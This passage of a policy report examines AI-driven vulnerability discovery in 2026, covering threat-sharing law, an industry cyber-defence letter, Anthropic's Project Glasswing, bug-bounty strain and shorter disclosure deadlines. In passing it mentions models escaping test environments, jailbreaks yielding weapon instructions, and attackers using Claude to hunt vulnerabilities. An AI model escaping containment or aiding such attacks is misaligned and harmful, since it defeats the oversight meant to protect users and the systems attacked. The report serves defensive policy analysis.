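Even a permanent renewal would not settle what the law covers. An attacker's server address is plainly a cyber threat indicator, but a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon may not be, since nobody has attacked a computer in the usual sense. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would like Congress to add terms for newer problems such as distillation attacks. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law and on when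 the government might have to disclose what companies tell it in confidence. Without that guidance, cautious lawyers will probably advise developers to share less than the law allows.

### The August 2026 letter

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter about defending against attacks that use AI. OODA Loop's *We have a limited window* counted 116 signatories. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) linked the letter to concern after that summer's escapes from test environments.

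The signatories warned that such attacks would become far more common within months. They set out tasks for four groups, in the text of OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*:

- **Every organisation** should treat cyber defence as urgent and fix its most dangerous weaknesses.
- **Security firms and technology partners** should share threat intelligence and help essential services to install and check defences.
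- **Governments** should pay for defence where money is short and strengthen existing channels for sharing intelligence.
- **Leading AI companies** should give defenders access to models, money and training. They should also make agents traceable, disclose vulnerabilities privately, and share tools and threat assessments.

The letter commits its signatories to very little. It specifies no funding amounts, deadlines or penalties, and assigns nobody to check what signatories do, so a company could sign it and change nothing without breaking any specific promise. The closest thing to a test is the suggestion that security firms measure their progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work, but the letter sets no targets.

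Several of the requests would also bring business to the signatories. Hospitals and water companies that follow the advice will need AI models and security products, and the letter asks governments to help pay for defence. Many of these organisations are badly protected, so the advice may still be right.

The AI companies also left competing AI developers off their list of people to share with, which includes governments, security partners and the maintainers of open-source software. Yet only five weeks earlier, OpenAI's public disclosure had prompted a competitor to search its own records. The signatories could have promised to tell one another, within a fixed number of days, whenever a model escaped a test.

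## Bounties and disclosure deadlines when AI finds the bugs

AI developers used to mainly receive vulnerability reports, but in 2026 they became some of the largest senders, because their models can find bugs in other people's source code much faster than human researchers can. Bounties and disclosure deadlines date from a time when finding a vulnerability was slow and expensive. Now the slow part is confirming the bugs, fixing them and installing the fixes, and much of that work falls to small teams like the one that maintains curl.

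### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release, to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain essential software received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security.

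The model had already found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Maintainers had fixed both before the announcement. For many vulnerabilities that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that it had them in April.

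By June the project was growing to about 200 partners, who had found more than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 had so far been rated high or critical. The partners found an average of more than 1,000 verified vulnerabilities a day, whereas the curl team confirmed about eighty in five years.

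Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only a limited number of partners. But the partners who answered may have been the ones with the most to report.

It is harder to find out how many of these vulnerabilities anyone has fixed. At the launch, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the repairs it could disclose, but the Reuters story doesn't give the number of repairs. Anthropic has acknowledged that the bottleneck is now disclosure, verification and patching, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*.

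In an early outside check, a researcher named Garrity searched the CVE catalogue and found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 40 might have come from Glasswing, and 28 of those 40 concerned Firefox. The website State of AI concludes from this that the talk of thousands of vulnerabilities was overstated. The search is weak evidence for that, because vulnerabilities under embargo have no public details yet, companies often fix their own servers without a CVE entry, and an entry may not mention the tool that found the bug. The search does show that outsiders could confirm little of the work at that stage.

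### Who may use the strongest models

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had let vetted security teams use its less powerful models with reduced safeguards. The combined programme has three tiers, all of which include Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and future models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware and similar tasks | Security teams, operators of essential services, open-source maintainers, and researchers who have reported vulnerabilities before |
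| Red Team | Also authorised attacks on systems to test their defences | Organisations only |
| Specialized | The fewest restrictions, for testing systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government, including existing Glasswing members |

OpenAI started earlier and let in more people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on a task for hours or days. Verified defenders would get more of the model's hacking abilities than ordinary users, who would get it with standard safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, with extra tiers for people who passed stricter checks. At the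 time, only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview.

A larger programme reaches more maintainers of small but important projects, but it also gives impostors more chances to get through the checks. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it kept Mythos Preview restricted because it had no safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse, and knew of no other developer that did. Anthropic has since moved some way towards OpenAI's approach by accepting individual researchers.

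Restricting a model does less to keep vulnerabilities hidden if public models can find them too. The security firm Aisle repeated some of Mythos Preview's discoveries with older, cheaper models that anyone could use, according to State of AI. Repeating a discovery is easier than making it, since the second searcher knows there is a bug to find. But Hacktron's researchers used a publicly available Claude model to find the memory overflow that led them to OpenAI's source code, though they needed a newer one to turn it into a reliable attack. This suggests that restricting models does more to prevent people from writing attacks than from finding bugs. Anthropic's tiers roughly follow this distinction.

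### False reports and true ones

Anyone can ask a public model to find vulnerabilities in open-source code, and many people now do so in the hope of a reward. In March 2026 Google complained that some AI-written reports to its open-source bounty made up how to trigger a bug or described bugs that barely affected security. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions. The statement it quoted was narrower. In it, Google demanded better proof, such as a reproduction in the company's automated testing service or a patch that the project had already accepted.

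Despite the stricter rule, invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed Google's reviewers, and in early October the company stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The freeze lasts until the end of the year, and Google expects to give an update in the first quarter of 2027 (BriefTea, *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*).

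Keverenge noted that the timing was awkward because Google had spent much of 2026 praising AI for speeding up bug hunting. The two positions are compatible because Google's own tools filter out weak findings before an engineer sees them. Outside reports may not have been checked this way, so Google's staff have to do the filtering.

The Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that paid Satiro for the curl overflow, suspended its rewards in the spring. HackerOne gave a different explanation, quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, saying that AI was finding more vulnerabilities, more quickly, and that the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Node.js, a widely used platform for web applications, was among the first projects to lose its funding, and it still accepts reports but no longer pays for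 them.

Google complained mainly about false reports, while HackerOne complained about genuine ones. A programme can reject false reports by demanding proof, but that doesn't help maintainers who already have more genuine vulnerabilities than they can fix. Paying people to find more adds to the backlog. Funding repairs might help these maintainers more, which is a reason to welcome Anthropic's $4 million in donations, even though that is small next to the $100 million in credits for finding more bugs.

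#### The maintainers' accounts

Maintainers discussed the problem in late April on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source software security. Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Stanley wondered whether to stop using embargoes for vulnerabilities found this way, because somebody else could probably find them with little effort.

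He also worried that AI services train on what their users type. If a maintainer asks a model to help fix a secret vulnerability, a later version might reveal it to another user. Stanley thought there must be some delay before this could happen but did not know how long. Two people who show the same code to the same model may well get the same answer, so a vulnerability can be rediscovered even without such a leak.

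Clemens Lang of Red Hat's cryptography team replied in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that this was already happening. He wrote that several independent groups using language models had reported the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, argued that maintainers should treat any vulnerability found by a language model as already public.

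Lang's message is good evidence that duplicates occur, but he gave no count, so it doesn't show how common they are. Bachmeyer's conclusion goes further than the evidence. Ten researchers who know about a bug and report it privately are much less dangerous than an announcement that every criminal can read. Even harmless duplicates waste time, because someone has to recognise that two differently worded reports describe the same bug. They also disappoint finders, since a bounty usually goes only to the first person to report the bug.

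### Paying more for proof

OpenAI, by contrast, raised its rewards in November 2026, with a bonus for high-quality reports. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI values a reliable proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack works, because it isolates the bug, shows when an attacker could exploit it and makes the impact clear. Engineers can then write a fix sooner. OpenAI's engineers also use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes, through a system called Defense Factory.

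A higher reward does not by itself discourage bad reports. In an invented example, an automated report costs its sender $1 and one in a hundred earns $500, so sending a hundred reports makes a profit of $400. If the triage team spends half an hour on each, the 99 worthless ones take almost 50 hours. Doubling the reward raises the sender's profit to $900 and saves the team no time.

The calculation changes if the programme can quickly reject reports that lack a working demonstration. Suppose a convincing demonstration costs $20 to produce, even for a bug that turns out not to exist. A hundred attempts would cost $2,000, so the sender would do better to check the bugs first. OpenAI's bonus encourages this only weakly, because it rewards good reports but doesn't make poor ones more expensive to send.

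Open-source bounties may also be more exposed than OpenAI's. A model can scan thousands of public files without touching a live system, but much of the code behind ChatGPT is private, so a finder has to show that a bug has an effect on the live system. Google has changed its other bounties along similar lines. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google now prefers short reports with little more than the steps to reproduce the bug. Google reduced some rewards for its Chrome browser and raised some for Android, and still expected to pay out more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million of 2025.

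Paying for demonstrations conflicts with the safeguards on the models. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 treat writing an exploit as high-risk work, and a proof of concept is often a small exploit. A researcher with verified access can produce a proof of concept more easily than a newcomer, who needs a record of past reports to join Anthropic's Defense tier as an individual. The newcomer can still write the demonstration by hand.

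### Thirty days instead of ninety

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic shortened the deadlines it sets when it reports vulnerabilities in other people's software, because a vulnerability is now less likely to stay private for months.

| Step in Anthropic's policy | Current period | For reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline before publication, high and critical vulnerabilities | 90 days | 30 days |
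| Deadline before publication, all others | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait before asking an outside coordinator to help with a silent maintainer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Deadline when attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability | 7 days | 7 days |

The new disclosure periods look less radical compared with CERT/CC's, which has been 45 days since 2000. Google's Project Zero is also moving to shorter periods in 2027.

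Anthropic allows exceptions to the new deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run essential services, and for faults in a shared technical standard. In those cases it will agree on a timetable with the vendor. The deadlines also do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, a free service that uses Anthropic's models to check open-source projects.

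To make the deadlines easier to meet, Anthropic promises to send a patch or a temporary workaround with its reports where possible. It also promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. The pace may matter more than the deadline to a team of volunteers, who could perhaps meet a 30-day limit for one vulnerability but not for forty at once.

Anthropic did not strictly enforce the old deadline. Some high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities were still unpublished more than 90 days after Anthropic reported them, and it has given their maintainers another 30 days before it publishes. Vendors that have seen one deadline pass without consequence may not take the next one seriously, so the effect of the change will depend on whether Anthropic enforces the new deadline.

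The case for a shorter deadline has three premises: other people will soon find the same bug, some of them will be attackers with similar tools, and AI can help vendors write fixes faster. One vulnerability in server firmware is relevant to all three.

### One firmware flaw and two finders

Firmware is the software that runs first when a computer is switched on. Most hardware makers build theirs from EDK II, free code maintained by the TianoCore project. In April 2008 a programmer introduced a wrong length calculation into the part that loads an operating system over a network. An attacker who could reach a machine during this loading could send it an oversized error message, overflow a block of memory and crash it. An attacker who also knew the exact firmware version could run code before the operating system started.

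The mistake in EDK II lasted 18 years. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, maintainers revised the code four times, and auditors and automated testing projects examined it, but none of them noticed the mistake. That part of EDK II had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on Gemini. In a laboratory test, the team exploited the flaw to start an unapproved operating system while Secure Boot, the feature meant to prevent this, was still on. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September by reading the code. The flaw, now CVE-2026-97631, has a severity score of 9.5 out of 10.

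The finders had arranged to keep the vulnerability secret until January 2027. But in September, the firmware supplier AMI described it and included a fix in a public proposal to change the EDK II code. TianoCore published an advisory on 22 October, after the finders learned of the post, according to Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026).

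A company that needed to know the secret therefore revealed it through an ordinary mistake. Other embargoes failed the same month. Kershaw (2026) reported in *This Week In Security* that details of a vulnerability in PHP, a language that runs many websites, appeared on a public forum a day early, and that someone sent a batch of Linux vulnerabilities to a public mailing list instead of the private one. Anthropic did not cite leaks as a reason for its new policy, but they support it, since someone else could make such a mistake during each extra month of secrecy.

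### How likely is rediscovery?

Nobody reported the firmware flaw for 18 years, and then two companies found it within about four months. That would be a striking coincidence unless AI made the second discovery much more likely, which fits Anthropic's statement that it is seeing more rediscovery. Anthropic has not published the rate of rediscovery, and this one case cannot be used to estimate it, because the case drew attention for being a duplicate.

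The timing also counts against the argument that 90 days is too long. If Google had reported the flaw at the end of May and published the details after 90 days, they would have come out in late August, shortly before Anthropic's model found the flaw. The model rediscovered it during a much longer embargo, of the kind Anthropic's new policy still permits for software that is hard to update.

#### An illustration

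If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that somebody else finds a given vulnerability, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one rediscovery in *n* days is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 26 per cent after 30 days, 36 per cent after 45 and 60 per cent after 90. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.1 per cent a day, the chance would be about 3 per cent after 30 days and 9 per cent after 90.

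More vendors will also miss a shorter deadline. Suppose vendors fix 60 out of 100 vulnerabilities within 30 days and another 30 within 90 days. A 30-day deadline would make 40 public without a fix, compared with 10 under a 90-day deadline. But the longer deadline would leave those 40 open to rediscovery for up to 60 more days. At a rate of 1 per cent a day, at most 18 would be rediscovered, and fewer in practice because vendors would fix many of them during that time.

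On these figures the longer deadline is better. It prevents 30 publications of unfixed bugs, each of which would inform every attacker, and allows at most 18 rediscoveries, some by researchers who would just report the bug again.

But the calculation assumes that vendors work at the same speed whatever the deadline. If a 30-day limit led them to fix 85 vulnerabilities in the first month instead of 60, 15 would become public without a fix, only five more than under the longer deadline, and users would get many of the other fixes weeks earlier. The shorter deadline would then probably be better. Project Zero's experience suggests that vendors do respond to pressure, though its evidence comes partly from large companies, whose paid security staff can speed up more easily than volunteers can.

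#### Do attackers have the same tools?

Rediscovery is most harmful when the second finder is an attacker, and some attackers are using AI to look for vulnerabilities. A Chinese-speaking group had Claude search security products for them, and Google believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown vulnerability.

Both finders in the firmware case were leading AI developers, and one used a model that nobody outside the company could buy, so the case does not show that attackers keep pace with the best-equipped defenders. By 2 December there were no reports of attackers exploiting the flaw, although attack code had reportedly appeared in three public collections on GitHub, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring, because code that runs before the operating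 system may leave few traces for ordinary security software to find.

Attackers can also find a flaw by working backwards from a public fix. Anthropic's 30-day wait before releasing full technical details gives users some time to install a patch, but it protects them much less when the project is open source.

### Fast patches and slow repairs

AI helped a great deal with the first part of the repair. Anthropic's model wrote a fix for EDK II, tests for it, versions for older releases and rules for detecting an attack. Researchers checked the work before sending the fix to the maintainers. When Google opened its AI bounty, it described its own similar tool, CodeMender, in which one set of agents writes a patch and another looks for faults in it before a person approves it. TianoCore merged the firmware fix on 15 October, roughly six weeks after Anthropic's discovery and five months after Google's.

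Even with a patch from an AI and no regular maintainer to argue about it, the central project took longer than Anthropic's new 30-day limit. It is unclear how much of that time the work needed, because the embargo was due to last until January and nobody had much reason to hurry until the leak.

The merged fix protects a physical server only after the hardware maker builds the corrected code into that model's firmware and tests it, and the owner installs it. HPE had new firmware for many of its servers by mid-November. Supermicro was releasing fixes model by model, with fixes for many older boards available only on request. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. ThreatRoundup reports that Anthropic estimates 6 to 12 months or more for critical firmware repairs in general.

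If the 1 per cent daily chance applied here, somebody would rediscover the flaw within six months about 84 per cent of the time. The vulnerabilities that take longest to repair are therefore the least likely to stay secret until the repair is complete. Anthropic's exception gives vendors of such software more time, but it doesn't make rediscovery during that time any less likely.

Keeping the flaw secret until every server has the fix is thus unrealistic, and publishing it has some benefits in the meantime. Owners can turn off network start-up on machines that don't need it and isolate the network used by those that do, but they probably won't unless they know about the flaw. These steps matter in data centres, where, according to MadRobot's *Unreleased Anthropic AI finds 18-year-old server firmware flaw* (2026), many servers try to start over the network every time they power on.

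For vulnerabilities like this one, a finder could first publish a warning with the protective steps and as little technical detail as possible, then publish the rest once most vendors have fixes ready. This works less well for open-source software, because the public code change reveals so much about the flaw. According to ThreatRoundup, TianoCore's maintainers now argue from this case that keeping such discoveries secret achieves little when somebody else's AI can easily repeat them.
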